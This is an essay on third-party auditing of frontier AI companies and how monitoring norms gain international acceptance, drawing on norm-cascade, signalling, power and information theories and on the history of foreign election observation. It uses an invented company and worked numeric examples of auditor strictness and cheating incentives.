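# Third-party auditing of AI systems: how monitoring norms emerge and gain international acceptance

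## What an AI audit is and what makes monitoring an international norm

In a third-party audit of an AI system, a body that is neither part of the AI company nor its customer checks the company's systems or practices against stated criteria. Outsiders have long inspected company accounts, food supplies and consumer products in this way, but the practice is still new for AI. Most of the debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines these as models no more than a year behind the best. Calls for outside checks have multiplied. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) covers state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans in the United States alone. There is still no settled international expectation that AI companies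 must accept audits, and no settled view of what a proper audit contains.

### The parts of an audit

*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), a general guide from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), uses terms that fit AI well enough. It defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering objective evidence and judging how far it meets a set of criteria. The organisation being audited is the auditee. The criteria are requirements, which may come from a law, a published standard or the auditee's own policies. Evidence means records, statements and other information that the auditor can verify. The auditor compares the evidence with the criteria to produce findings, then draws a conclusion from the findings as a whole.

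That list leaves out the people who rely on the result. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes international standards for financial auditors, includes them in its definition of an assurance engagement, the category that includes audits. Under the framework in IAASB's *2021 Handbook Volume 3* (2021), an assurance engagement needs at least three separate parties: the practitioner who does the checking, the party responsible for what is being checked, and the intended users of the report. Advising a company for its own benefit is consulting, not assurance, and under the framework consultants should avoid using the word "audit" in their reports.

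Suppose a company called Corvane sells a language model and has published a safety policy with three commitments. It will test every new model's ability to help with cyberattacks before releasing it. Its safeguards will block at least 95 percent of a fixed list of dangerous requests. No more than forty employees will be able to copy the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that a thief would need to run the model.

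Corvane, the auditee, gives a non-profit auditor access, and the auditor uses the three commitments as its criteria. For evidence, it reads the dated test logs, sends the dangerous requests to the model, checks the access records for the model's weights and interviews engineers. It finds that the cyberattack tests ran two weeks before release, that the model refused 97 percent of the requests, and that 61 people could copy the weights. It concludes that Corvane kept two commitments for this version of the model and broke the third. A hospital choosing a supplier, an insurer pricing a policy and a regulator in another country rely on the report.

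What an audit can show depends on its criteria. The auditor in this example never asked whether 95 percent is good enough, or whether the list covers the right dangers, because Corvane wrote the policy. An audit against a company's own promises shows whether the company keeps them, but judging whether they are adequate requires criteria from another source. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024), in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, asked whether an AI system should pass at 50, 80 or 81 percent, and gave no answer. Two years later, the Center for Democracy and Technology still saw little agreement about which risks matter most, and said it is notoriously hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want.

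### Who checks, and what they check

A first-party audit is one in which Corvane's own safety team examines the model. If the hospital sends engineers to inspect Corvane before signing a contract, the audit is second-party, because the hospital is a customer with its own interest in the outcome. An independent organisation conducts a third-party audit. ISO counts both private certification bodies and government agencies as third parties.

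Outsiders tend to discount first-party audits. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) explain that companies run internal audits in different ways and seldom share the results. Companies also have a conflict of interest. As Brundage and colleagues point out, the company that judges whether a model is safe also wants to launch it on time, and may press its safety staff to narrow their checks or sign off early. An outside audit reduces this conflict but doesn't eliminate it, since the auditor may still depend on the company for fees and access.

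Some outsiders who test a model are not auditing it. *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, describes assessors whom a developer brings in for specialist knowledge or for extra help during a busy testing period. They add to the developer's own work and focus less on whether its safety claims are correct.

People most often confuse "audit" with "evaluation". An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, though Brundage and colleagues also use the word for studies of the organisation behind a model. Sending the dangerous requests to Corvane's model and counting refusals is an evaluation. It becomes one piece of audit evidence when an independent body compares the 97 percent result with the 95 percent Corvane promised and reports the comparison to people who will act on it. Research papers often fail to separate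 the two clearly. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of work on AI "system integration audits", found that most of these audits had no external, independent auditor. More than 66 percent were concepts or proposals, and as a group they looked more like evaluations than formal audits.

Audits also differ in their object:

- An audit of a model asks how the model behaves. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), it consists of evaluations and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour. Some of these tests require access to the model's inner workings.
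- An audit of a company's practices asks how people there behave: who can copy the weights, who can stop a release, what staff do after an incident. Other high-risk industries have more experience with audits of this type, and they may expose fewer secrets.
- An audit of public claims takes a particular statement, such as how much computing power went into training a model, and establishes whether it is true.

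The Corvane audit mixed all three, and there is a good argument for doing so. A model can pass every behavioural test and still leak from a company with poor security, or cause harm inside the company before any customer uses it. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to test one component and draw conclusions about the whole organisation.

### Why publication is not enough

A simpler remedy would be for AI companies to publish their test results and policies for anyone to judge. Published material helps, and outsiders can do a good deal without privileged access. Verma and colleagues cite an audit by the news organisation ProPublica of COMPAS, software that US courts used to predict reoffending. The audit reported bias against defendants of color.

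Frontier AI companies, though, have to keep some information confidential. Explaining in detail how their safeguards work helps people who want to break them, and companies already withhold details of how they think someone might use a model to build biological or chemical weapons. If Corvane published the names of the 61 people with access to its weights, a thief would know whom to target, whereas an auditor can read the names and publish only the number.

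Published test results can also be hard to interpret. A refusal rate of 97 percent means little to someone who does not know how the testers chose the requests, or whether they gave up after one attempt at each. Brundage and colleagues observe that public documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test, and rarely allow a reader to tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Companies use some models only internally. Several of these researchers work for organisations that assess AI models and would presumably gain from a larger market for audits, so their enthusiasm calls for some caution, but their point about confidentiality seems sound.

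The public cannot see the evidence behind an audit, so it must trust the auditor's reading of that evidence. Verma and colleagues therefore distinguish transparency, which means that information about a system is available, from auditability, which means that the system can be checked systematically and independently through its logs, documentation and traceable data. How much trust an audit deserves depends on its depth, which proposed grades called assurance levels are meant to indicate.

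### What makes a norm

Political scientists generally define a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity" (Finnemore and Sikkink 1998, *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*). "Appropriate" implies that actors ought to follow the norm, so breaking it attracts disapproval.

A monitoring norm is a shared expectation that a certain kind of actor accepts outside monitoring, so that an actor who refuses has to explain why. Nobody can observe a shared expectation directly, but we can infer it from the way people justify going against it. Finnemore and Sikkink use the example of American landmines in South Korea. The United States kept the mines but went to some trouble to explain why, which it would not have needed to do without an emerging norm against landmines. We can test for a norm of AI auditing in the same way, by checking whether those who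 refuse audits feel they have to justify it.

No one can create a norm by announcing it. Finnemore (2017), in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms*, notes that American condemnation of commercial cyber espionage did not amount to a norm, and that one began to form only when China, Britain and other G20 countries signed on. She also distinguishes norms from principles, which state a goal without saying who must do what. "AI should be safe" is a principle, while "Frontier developers should admit an independent auditor before each major release" gives developers a specific duty and could become a norm if enough of the relevant people came to believe it.

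If ten AI companies hire auditors because it helps their sales, and nobody thinks worse of an eleventh that does not, auditing is a common practice but not a norm. An expectation exists when the eleventh company has to explain why it has not hired an auditor. A norm can also have force without being universally followed, as the norm against landmines did even though a powerful state was not following it. Repetition sometimes turns a practice into an expectation, and Finnemore thinks much of the internet's basic engineering acquired its norms that way.

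The World Trade Organization defines a technical standard as a document, approved by a recognised body, that provides rules or guidelines for common and repeated use and with which compliance is not mandatory. ANSI's *Standards Alliance Handbook* (2022) reproduces this definition. An auditor could, for example, use ISO 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI, as criteria. A company may ignore ISO 42001 without breaking any law. That changes when a regulator refers to the standard in a rule, as the International Trade Centre's *International standards* explains. Compliance then becomes a legal duty that the state can enforce.

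Laws and norms often support each other, and many professional norms in cybersecurity began as best practices before legislators wrote them into law. But a legal text is weak evidence of a shared belief. Finnemore gives the example of Saudi Arabia, which has signed the international convention against discrimination against women. A statute requiring AI audits would therefore bind companies in one country, but it would not show whether anyone elsewhere thinks AI companies should accept audits.

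### What would count as international acceptance

Election observation is a monitoring norm with nearly complete international acceptance. By 2006, foreign observers were monitoring more than 80 percent of the world's elections (Hyde 2011, *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma*). When Iran did not invite any in 2009, politicians and newspapers in several countries treated their absence as a reason to doubt the result. Hyde compares this to weapons inspections, where outsiders assume that a country that refuses inspectors has illicit weapons.

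International acceptance of AI audits would mean that many countries adopt them, people trust the reports across borders, and refusing an audit has consequences. Adoption is still limited. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that over half of the monitoring provisions it counted leave the regulated party to monitor itself, and just 14 percent name anyone else. Trust across borders usually depends on arrangements such as accreditation, in which a higher body formally recognises an auditor as competent and independent, and mutual recognition, in which one country agrees to accept audits or certificates made in another. International networks for this exist in other fields, but *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) notes that they must still extend their work to AI. The AI equivalent of the consequences Iran faced would be foreign buyers,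 insurers and ministers assuming that an unaudited developer has something to hide.

Norms vary in strength, and Finnemore and Sikkink allow for regional ones. For example, an expectation of AI audits could be strong in Europe and absent elsewhere.

### Consent, spread and honesty

Whether such an expectation can form depends on three questions. The first is why a company would consent to an outside audit, which costs money, exposes secrets and may end in an embarrassing report. The second is how the practice spreads from a few willing companies to reluctant ones, and from one country to another. The third is what keeps monitors honest enough that their reports deserve to be believed. The answers may conflict, because a lenient auditor is easier to invite than a strict one, and a practice that spreads through leniency is of little use to the people who rely on it.

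Older monitoring regimes offer evidence on all of these questions, but a large limitation is that most of them monitor states. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes how the Financial Action Task Force (which combats money laundering), the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Maritime Organization check whether governments have adopted good rules and, in some cases, whether they enforce them. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the nuclear inspectorate, works with the consent of the states that sign up and cannot enforce anything by itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) predicts that any AI counterpart would face the same constraint.

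An AI auditor, by contrast, inspects a private company. Norms can bind companies too, and audits of accounts and supply chains are closer precedents here. But a company can consent only for itself, and its home government can require an audit it does not want. The government may also forbid an audit the company would accept, particularly if the auditor comes from a rival country and asks to see model weights or security arrangements. The rival government would then have to decide whether to believe a report from an auditor it did not choose, about a system its own experts have never examined.

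## Theories of why the monitored let monitors in

A government that invites monitors takes a risk it could avoid by refusing them. Political scientists have offered at least four explanations for why governments invite them anyway. Campaigners may persuade some governments, which others then imitate. Honest governments may invite monitors to prove their honesty, and dishonest ones then copy them. A powerful state or a large buyer may demand monitoring as a condition of doing business. Governments may also accept scrutiny in exchange for information about what their rivals are doing. Much of this reasoning also applies to companies, with customers, investors and regulators taking the place of donors and allies.

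### Advocacy and imitation

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life cycle of a norm into three stages. During emergence, people they call norm entrepreneurs try to convince governments that a new standard of conduct is right. If enough governments agree, a norm cascade follows, in which more governments adopt the norm, and faster, because others already have. The last stage is internalisation, when governments follow the norm out of habit and nobody argues about it any more.

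The Red Cross began with a norm entrepreneur, the Genevan banker Henry Dunant. His experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859 led him to help found an organisation to protect the wounded and the people who treat them. He and his colleagues had to persuade commanders not to treat captured medical staff as spoils of war. Such campaigners make the early sacrifices themselves, as the suffragettes did when they went on hunger strike and refused to pay taxes. Finnemore and Sikkink think it is very hard to explain such people without reference to empathy, altruism and belief in a cause.

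Women's suffrage also provides the clearest figures for a cascade. After the Seneca Falls conference of 1848, it took until 1930 for twenty states, about a third of the total at the time, to give women the vote, all under strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home. Some 48 more followed in the next twenty years, including countries with no domestic pressure. The campaign against landmines moved much faster. About a third of the world's states supported a ban by May 1997, and by December the number had doubled to 124.

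Finnemore and Sikkink conclude from cases like these that a cascade rarely starts before a third of states have adopted the norm. Which states adopt it also matters, because some are "critical", meaning the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. France and Britain were critical to the landmine ban because they produced landmines, while a country that neither made nor used them was not. But a norm can spread without the agreement of every critical state, as the landmine ban did without the United States.

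Once a norm cascade is under way, governments join because they want to belong and to be seen as legitimate, and because their leaders want to think well of themselves. Foreign opinion matters to them partly because their own citizens notice it. If these are their motives, governments that feel insecure about their reputation should adopt a new norm most eagerly. In AI, a newcomer or a developer recovering from a scandal would then accept audits before the market leader does.

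This theory explains well why norms last. Professional training teaches people to value some things above others, and repeated dealings become habits. If AI engineers came to see outside audits as a normal part of their work, companies might continue them long after people stopped campaigning for them.

Finnemore and Sikkink's account is weaker on why a norm takes off. They acknowledge that no theory explains why tipping occurs or predicts when it will, and that many norms never reach that point. The figure of one third is a pattern found in past campaigns among many states, whereas a third of frontier AI developers might be two or three companies. The idea of a critical state transfers better, because an auditing norm would mean little if the developer with the most dangerous model stayed outside it.

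The content of an auditing norm may also make it harder to spread. The campaigns that spread best across cultures tend to concern equality before the law or bodily harm to vulnerable people, especially harm with a short link between cause and injury. A temperance campaign never reached a tipping point, though many of the people who ran it also fought slavery and promoted women's suffrage. Auditing is a procedure several steps away from any injury, so its advocates would have to work harder to make people care about it.

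Advocacy also has trouble explaining why governments that rig elections invite observers. Such governments have not accepted the case for clean elections, and they could make a less risky gesture than letting in people who may expose them. Hyde adds that election observation had spread widely before there was much of a campaign for it.

### Signalling

Hyde's alternative draws on signalling, which means showing a hidden quality through an act that would be a greater burden to those who lack it. Signalling is a common remedy for a problem the economist George Akerlof described in 1970. Used-car buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones will offer only an average price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and withdraw them, which lowers the average quality of the remaining cars, and the price falls again. The seller of a sound car can signal its quality with a long warranty, which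 is affordable because few buyers will claim on it.

According to Hyde, powerful states began to reward democracy with extra aid, investment, membership of international organisations and prestige, which she calls the "democracy premium", but they could not easily see which governments were committed to democracy. "True democrats", who do not rig elections, invited foreign observers because they had little to hide. "Pseudo-democrats", who cheat if they fear losing, saw that inviting observers worked and did the same. Eventually these powerful states came to believe that every honest government invites observers, and they took a refusal as an admission of guilt. Nobody had to campaign for the norm or even want it, and pseudo-democrats would have been better off without it, even though their invitations helped to create it.

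Hyde also presents the decision as a formal game. Let A be the premium and Y the "sovereignty cost" of admitting foreigners, such as resentment at home. A true democrat who wins elections with probability p invites observers when:

A > Y / p

By cheating, a pseudo-democrat raises its chance of winning to q. It must spend an extra amount C to cheat in front of observers, who still find the fraud with probability r. It invites them when:

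A > (Y + C) / (q × (1 − r))

With the invented values Y = 1, p = 0.5, C = 2, q = 0.8 and r = 0.3, an honest government invites observers once the premium exceeds 2, and a cheating government does so once it exceeds about 5.4. Between those two figures only honest governments invite observers, which game theorists call a separating equilibrium. Above 5.4 both types do, which is a pooling equilibrium, so only the observers' report can distinguish them. If observers found 80 percent of fraud instead of 30 percent, the cheating government would not invite them until the premium reached almost 19.

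The game models a single decision at one point in time and does not explain why the premium changes. Hyde bases the account of gradually shifting expectations on the history of the practice, not on the game.

### Signalling in numbers

A second invented example shows how useful a report is to its readers. Suppose 100 AI companies have promised to block dangerous requests, but only 60 do so. All 100 admit auditors, who never accuse a company that keeps its promise. The example varies the detection probability, which is the chance that an auditor finds and reports an existing violation.

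If the detection probability is 0.3, auditors catch 12 of the 40 cheats. The other 28 receive clean reports along with the 60 honest companies, so 60 of the 88 companies with clean reports, or 68 percent, are honest. If the probability is 0.8, only 8 cheats receive clean reports, and the honest share rises to 60 of 68, or 88 percent. An auditor that passes everyone leaves the reader's confidence that a company is honest at 60 percent, the same as before the audit.

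Suppose a cheat gains 10 if customers believe it and loses 15 if an auditor catches it. If the auditor catches it with probability d, its expected gain from an audit is 10 × (1 − d) − 15 × d, or 10 − 25d. It therefore benefits from inviting an auditor only if d is below 0.4.

| Detection probability | Companies with clean reports | Share of these that are honest | Cheat's expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
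| 0 | 100 | 60% | +10 |
| 0.3 | 88 | 68% | +2.5 |
| 0.8 | 68 | 88% | −10 |

Suppose a company that is cheating expects to lose 10 if it is audited. If it loses nothing by refusing the audit, it refuses. If refusing means a certain loss of 12, it invites the auditor in, even though the auditor is as strict as before and the company is no more honest. A monitoring norm therefore changes the behaviour of companies that do not believe in it by increasing what they lose by refusing.

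Refusing an audit can come to hurt a company even if no one sets out to punish refusal. Suppose that at first only 20 of the 60 honest companies invite auditors, and none of the 40 cheats do. Half of the 80 companies without an audit are honest, so customers can infer little about a company from its lack of one. Once 55 honest companies have auditors, only 5 of the remaining 45 are honest, or 11 percent, and customers have good reason to avoid the whole group. Kelley, in *Assessing the Complex Evolution of Norms*, describes the same process among governments. As many honest governments invited observers, refusal became stigmatized, until inviting them was a reasonable gamble even for governments that meant to cheat.

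A cheating company could also reform by keeping its promise. It would then earn the 10 that honest companies earn, minus the cost of keeping the promise. If the audit detects cheating with probability 0.8 and refusing the audit costs 12, the company does better to reform as long as keeping the promise costs less than 20. Inducing cheats to reform is the main benefit of a strict audit that companies cannot comfortably refuse.

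Lenient monitors, which tend to approve whatever they inspect, remove most of that benefit. With an auditor whose detection probability is 0.1, the cheat's expected gain is 7.5, and reform is worthwhile only if it costs less than 2.5. A cheat that has to invite someone will therefore look for the auditor likely to give the most favourable report, which is known as auditor shopping. This works only while customers cannot tell auditors apart, because a clean report from an auditor known to be lenient would persuade nobody. Hyde finds that pseudo-democrats exploited differences in quality between observer organisations.

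Hyde argues that election observation spread because observers were imperfect. If they had caught every fraud, cheats would never have invited them, and observers would have gone only to elections that were already clean. Kelley expects some cheats to stop inviting monitors as the monitors gain experience. In the example, raising the detection probability from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the cheat's expected loss to 12.5, slightly more than the loss from refusing. Stricter audits may therefore drive away the companies that most need them, unless the loss from refusing also increases.

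### Limits of the signalling model

Signalling works only if the audience values a hidden quality, cannot observe it and doubts at first that it is there. In Hyde's formal game, the states that reward democracy initially think that fewer than half of governments are honest, so they do not reward an election held without observers. If AI customers assume that products are safe unless they hear otherwise, an honest developer gains little from proving that its products are safe.

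The model also explains little about how the first signal gets its meaning. The first honest government to invite observers gives up some sovereignty before anyone associates observers with democracy. Hyde says that governments must discover for themselves which signals work, because those who grant the benefits seldom specify them. The first AI company to invite outside auditors would face the same uncertainty. It might pay for a demanding audit and find that its customers give the result no more weight than marketing material.

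Observers can also misread a refusal. The United States took Saddam Hussein's resistance to weapons inspectors as a sign that Iraq had illicit weapons. Iraq had none, but according to Hyde, Saddam wanted rivals in the region and people at home to think it did. A government or company may care more about another audience than about the one asking for inspection. An honest AI developer might also turn down an audit because it does not trust the auditor to protect its model weights. Observers can safely infer guilt from refusal only when almost every honest actor has accepted monitoring.

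Some actors have no reason to signal. For a long time nobody expected established democracies to invite observers, because nobody doubted them, and one-party states had nothing to gain by it. Kelley expects two other groups to refuse, pariah governments certain to receive a bad report and governments so important to other states that criticism will not hurt them. The second group is more worrying for AI, because it could include a developer that a government depends on for its defence.

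Signalling also does little to make a norm last. Hyde predicts that if powerful states stopped caring about democracy, the norm of election observation would weaken, and pseudo-democrats would be the first to stop inviting observers.

### Power and market access

In the signalling example, refusing an audit hurt the company because of what customers inferred from the refusal. A sufficiently powerful party can impose a penalty for refusing directly. Suppose a hospital group provides a third of the revenue of Corvane, the imaginary AI company, and decides to buy only audited models. Corvane must then accept an audit or lose the contract, whatever the group thinks of its honesty.

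In international relations, the usual version of this argument is the theory of hegemonic stability, which Keohane (1982) both uses and criticises in *The Demand for International Regimes*. In this literature, a regime is a set of principles, norms, rules and procedures around which governments' expectations converge in some area, such as trade. According to the theory, strong regimes develop when one state holds most of the power and break down when power is divided. Setting up a regime takes a lot of resources, and states that contribute nothing may still benefit, so small states are inclined to leave the work to others. A dominant state gains enough from the regime to make this work worthwhile.

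Powerful states can also narrow the choices of weaker ones. An "imposed regime", in Keohane's term, is one that governments agree to within constraints set by the powerful. A weak state still chooses, and it may join because staying out would be worse. But coercion alone is seldom enough. Keohane argues in *After Hegemony* that hegemony itself depends on a kind of asymmetrical cooperation, which successful hegemons support and maintain.

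On this view, acceptance of monitoring should depend on how much the monitored need the party demanding it. Companies that sell mostly to that party should comply first, while those with other markets should hold out. Even companies with excellent reputations should have to comply, because the buyer's rule applies to them too. Kelley uses power mainly to explain why acceptance came when it did. During the Cold War, a government could obtain support by choosing a side. Afterwards, many governments needed new sponsors, and Western states increasingly wanted to see clean elections before giving support.

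Power explains well who bears the initial burden, but it does not explain why the powerful would ask for monitors in particular. The states that rewarded democracy did not at first say how a government should prove it was democratic, and Hyde finds little evidence that early advocates pressed governments to invite observers. Forced inspection also has practical limits. A host government can keep observers out of the country or away from the count, and an AI company could similarly restrict access to its logs and staff. A buyer that only needs a certificate for its files may not object, and its demand will then produce certificates but little scrutiny.

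A theory based on power alone also has difficulty explaining why, as Keohane notes, regimes did not immediately collapse as American dominance eroded in the 1970s. He concludes that governments must have been getting something else from them.

### Mutual need for information

According to Keohane, governments were partly getting information. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's result that independent parties can bargain their way to an efficient outcome if legal liability is clear, everyone has perfect information and bargaining costs nothing. None of these conditions holds between governments, so regimes are useful to the extent that they make up for what is missing.

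Keohane describes three information problems that can prevent an agreement that would benefit everyone. One party may know more than another, so the less informed party fears a bad bargain. An agreement may encourage carelessness, which economists call moral hazard, as when people take less care of insured property. And some parties make promises they do not intend to keep, or will be unable to keep if conditions get worse.

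Suppose Corvane and a competitor would each postpone a risky model if the other did the same. Neither can see inside the other's laboratory, so each suspects that the other would use the delay to get ahead. They might both admit the same auditor, each giving up some secrecy to learn whether its rival is keeping its word. The audience for each company's audit is then its rival, rather than the outsiders who hand out rewards in the signalling model.

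This theory predicts that secretive governments will find it harder to take part, because others trust them less. As Keohane puts it, governments need to "know their partners, not merely know about them". Demand for a permanent arrangement should also increase with what he calls issue density, the number and importance of the issues in an area, because settling them separately takes more work when they affect one another. Linking issues also discourages deception, because a government that cheats on one agreement risks retaliation over others. Two AI developers that share a security standard, a testing schedule and an incident hotline would have more to lose from cheating than two that share only one of these.

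This theory offers a reason why monitoring could outlast its sponsor. Once officials in different countries know each other and exchange reliable information, the arrangement becomes more valuable to them. Keohane borrows the economist Oliver Williamson's model of large firms, in which cooperation can settle at either a high or a low level. Conditions have to improve a great deal to move the group from low to high, but cooperation can then stay high even if conditions become too poor to have produced that move. An auditing arrangement might similarly need unusual circumstances to begin but be able to continue under ordinary ones.

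Keohane expects a regime to form only if an organiser, usually a government, will gain more from the regime than it puts into setting it up. A scheme for sharing research fails without strong states, but they have less reason to join than weak states, which have much to learn and little to give away. A trailing AI developer would probably learn more from shared audit findings than the leader would, and so might be keener on them.

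A further weakness is that people outside the arrangement have no say in it. Keohane acknowledges that some regimes, such as cartels, exist to impose costs on outsiders. AI companies that check one another's promises could agree to promise very little. The theory also explains one-way monitoring less well. A government that admits election observers does not receive information about someone else's elections in return, so Hyde treats theories of cooperation as explanations for mutually beneficial norms rather than costly ones.

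### Observations that would tell the theories apart

The four explanations can apply together. Kelley attributes the idea of election monitoring to earlier norms about democracy and human rights, its timing to the shift in power after the Cold War, and its rapid spread to the incentives of both honest and dishonest governments. Hyde suggests that different explanations roughly fit different kinds of norm. Cooperation explains norms that benefit all who follow them, campaigners explain norms that governments would not otherwise want to follow, and signalling explains cases in between, where there are rewards for having a quality that is hard to observe.

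The theories overlap, so much of the evidence fits more than one of them. Kelley rates each prediction by its certainty (how surely it follows if the theory is true) and its distinctiveness (how few other explanations would produce the same observation). A rise in the number of audited AI companies would do little to distinguish the four theories, since all of them predict it. Cheating by governments that have invited observers is much more useful evidence. It suggests that they invited observers out of calculation, because a government that truly believed in clean elections would not cheat.

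The theories differ more clearly on these points:

| Observation | Advocacy and imitation | Signalling | Power and market access | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What comes before the first audits | A campaign for audits | Rewards for safety, without a demand for audits | An explicit demand for audits | Agreements that rivals cannot check |
| Who accepts first | Those whom campaigners persuade | Honest actors with unproven reputations | Those most dependent on the party making the demand | Rivals with an interest in each other's conduct |
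| What actors with excellent reputations do | Accept, to set an example | Decline without penalty | Comply like everyone else | Accept, if partners still need to check |
| What happens when detection improves | Believers carry on | Cheats withdraw, reform or look for lenient monitors | Cheats stay if they need the market | The reports become more valuable and more actors join |
| What happens when rewards fade | Habit keeps the practice going | Cheats leave first | Members leave once the demand ends | Members stay while they use the information |

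Companies' stated reasons are weaker evidence, because a dishonest company can talk about responsibility as easily as an honest one. Kelley rates governments' statements about legitimacy low on distinctiveness. Justifications for refusing monitors can show that a norm exists, but not what produced it.

A company's decision to keep, drop or change its auditor may reveal more about its motives than its decision to hire one. If Corvane's hospital customers stopped requiring audits and Corvane kept its auditor, market power could not be the whole explanation. If Corvane instead switched to a more lenient auditor soon after the old one improved its tests, it would be acting like the cheat in the signalling model. A lower fee could also explain the switch, so a researcher would need to know what both auditors charged.

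## Historical case: how election observation became expected

Hyde and Kelley give different explanations for how foreign observation of national elections became a norm. In the 1950s, governments generally regarded elections as a purely domestic matter.

### The first invitations

Foreigners had observed votes long before the 1950s. A European commission observed elections in Moldavia and Wallachia in 1857, and in 1946 the Greek government admitted more than a thousand American, British and French observers. The United Nations oversaw votes in territories on their way to independence. In *International Election Observation*, Bordewich, Davis-Roberts and Carroll trace the phrase "free and fair" to the UN's report on one of these votes, the 1956 referendum in British Togoland. But the UN territories were not sovereign, and Greece had just come out of a world war, so neither case was an ordinary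 national election in a sovereign state.

In 1958, two governments asked the UN and the Organization of American States (OAS) for election observers, but neither received an official mission. Costa Rica's president, José Figueres, wanted his country's election to set an example for the region. The UN secretary-general supplied only a confidential list of suitable people. Later that year, the Cuban dictator Fulgencio Batista, who was losing American support and fighting Fidel Castro's rebels, made the same request. Both organisations refused, saying they had no facilities for supervising elections. Hyde notes that both democratising governments and dictatorships in trouble sought observers from the beginning.

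The main obstacle was the principle that states do not intervene in one another's affairs. The OAS found a way around it in January 1962, at the meeting where it suspended Cuba. Its members agreed that helping a government keep its existing commitments was not intervention if the government asked for the help. All of them had committed themselves to democracy, so observing elections could count as such help. The OAS secretary-general then sent three people to Costa Rica's next election without consulting the governing body, and called the trip technical assistance. By 1972 the OAS had observed elections in five more Latin American countries. Most of these early missions consisted of one or two observers who spent election day in the capital and seldom criticised anything. The OAS sent no missions between 1973 and 1976.

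The UN took much longer to agree to observe elections in sovereign states. Such states had been inviting it since 1957, but it first accepted in 1990, for Nicaragua's election. Private human rights groups began sending missions in the late 1970s, at first mainly because governments that barred human rights investigators would sometimes admit election observers. A British group that observed Guyana's 1980 election called it "fraudulent in every possible respect".

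### The jump around 1990

Kelley counted how many elections in "non-established democracies" had foreign monitors. The term covers countries that score 7 or below on Polity, a widely used scale of democracy.

| Period | Share of elections monitored |
|---|---|
| 1975–87 | under 10% on average |
| 1989 | 28% |
| 1990 | 44% |
| 1998 | nearly 70% |
| 2004 | 81.5% |

These figures cover only missions by 18 major organisations, so they slightly understate the total. Bordewich and colleagues report a later count by Kelley that reaches 85 percent in 2004. Hyde puts the share in the developing world above 80 percent by the late 1990s. Kelley's and Hyde's series end by 2006, so they cannot show whether observation has remained as common since.

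Between 1989 and 1990, the share passed one third, the level at which Finnemore and Sikkink expect a norm to start spreading quickly. International organisations changed their rules at about the same time. In November 1989 the OAS assembly recommended sending observers to any member that asked. In June 1990 the members of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), which included the United States and the Soviet Union, invited observers to all their future elections.

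The argument at the UN lasted longer. The Nicaraguan mission fell under a regional peace agreement, so its supporters could defend it as a matter of international security. Haiti's election later in 1990 had no such clear justification, and members disagreed over whether the UN could observe it. For about fifteen years, the General Assembly voted almost annually on two rival resolutions, one supporting "periodic and genuine elections" and the other defending national sovereignty against interference in elections. Kelley found that support for the first grew while support for the second shrank, and that by 2003 the second's title no longer included "non-interference". When the secretary-general asked members for their views in 1991, Cuba replied that the UN was a tool of the dominant power, but many governments that stressed sovereignty thought it compatible with outside help.

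Few people had expected such a fast change. In 1992 the legal scholar Thomas Franck predicted that monitoring would spread slowly, and only if established democracies invited monitors first. He thought other governments would hold back because inviting monitors amounted to admitting that their people did not trust them. The established democracies were actually the last to accept monitoring, and the United States, Britain, France and others began to receive observers regularly only in the 2000s, partly to answer complaints from Russia and other countries about double standards.

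### How Hyde and Kelley studied the rise

Hyde assembled records of 1,759 national elections in 157 countries between 1960 and 2006, and checked each against observer organisations' files and, from 1978, news reports. An election counted as observed only if an official foreign delegation took part. In 1995 Saddam Hussein's government announced it had invited 10,000 observers to an election in which he was the only candidate, but no delegation went, so the election did not count as observed.

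If leaders invited observers to obtain rewards for democracy, invitations should have come first from governments that could expect such rewards, which during the Cold War meant anti-communist ones. Nicaragua, which changed sides, was the only Soviet ally on Hyde's list of countries with observed elections before 1989. Three non-aligned countries, all former British colonies, were also on it, and the rest were American allies. This fits the theory, but some governments may instead be missing from the list because they had nobody to invite. The OAS and the Commonwealth supplied many of the early missions, and most countries on the list are Latin American states or former British colonies.

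Hyde then used a statistical model to estimate which elections had observers between 1991 and 2005, based on 710 elections in 146 countries. In this type of model, called a logit, the probability of observation is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here z is a constant plus the sum of the election's and country's characteristics, each multiplied by an estimated weight. With every characteristic at its median, the probability was 27 percent. Changing one characteristic at a time had these effects:

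| Change | Effect on the probability of observation |
|---|---|
| The country has had an observed election before | +62 points |
| The government's commitment to democracy is uncertain | +43 points |
| The opposition can compete | +18 points |
| The country is an established democracy | −20 points |
| The share of aid spent on promoting democracy rises from the 25th to the 75th percentile | +4 points |

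Hyde classed a government's commitment as uncertain if the country was holding its first multiparty election, had suspended earlier elections, or was run by a transitional government. This characteristic has a weight of 1.93, which multiplies the odds of observation by e^1.93, or about 7. For example, a probability of 27 percent would rise to roughly 70 percent. This result is the strongest support for the signalling theory, since governments with unproven reputations have the most to gain from a signal.

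The other results are less informative about motives. Habit, outside expectations and fear of a damaged reputation would each lead a government that had invited observers once to do so again. The effect of aid is small, but aid is only a rough measure of the reward each leader expected, which is what Hyde wanted to capture. The share of elections observed elsewhere in the region had no statistically significant effect when she added it to the model, which counts against simple imitation of neighbours. A larger limitation is that the model begins in 1991, after the steepest part of the rise, so it can explain who invited observers once they were widely available but not why the practice began to spread quickly.

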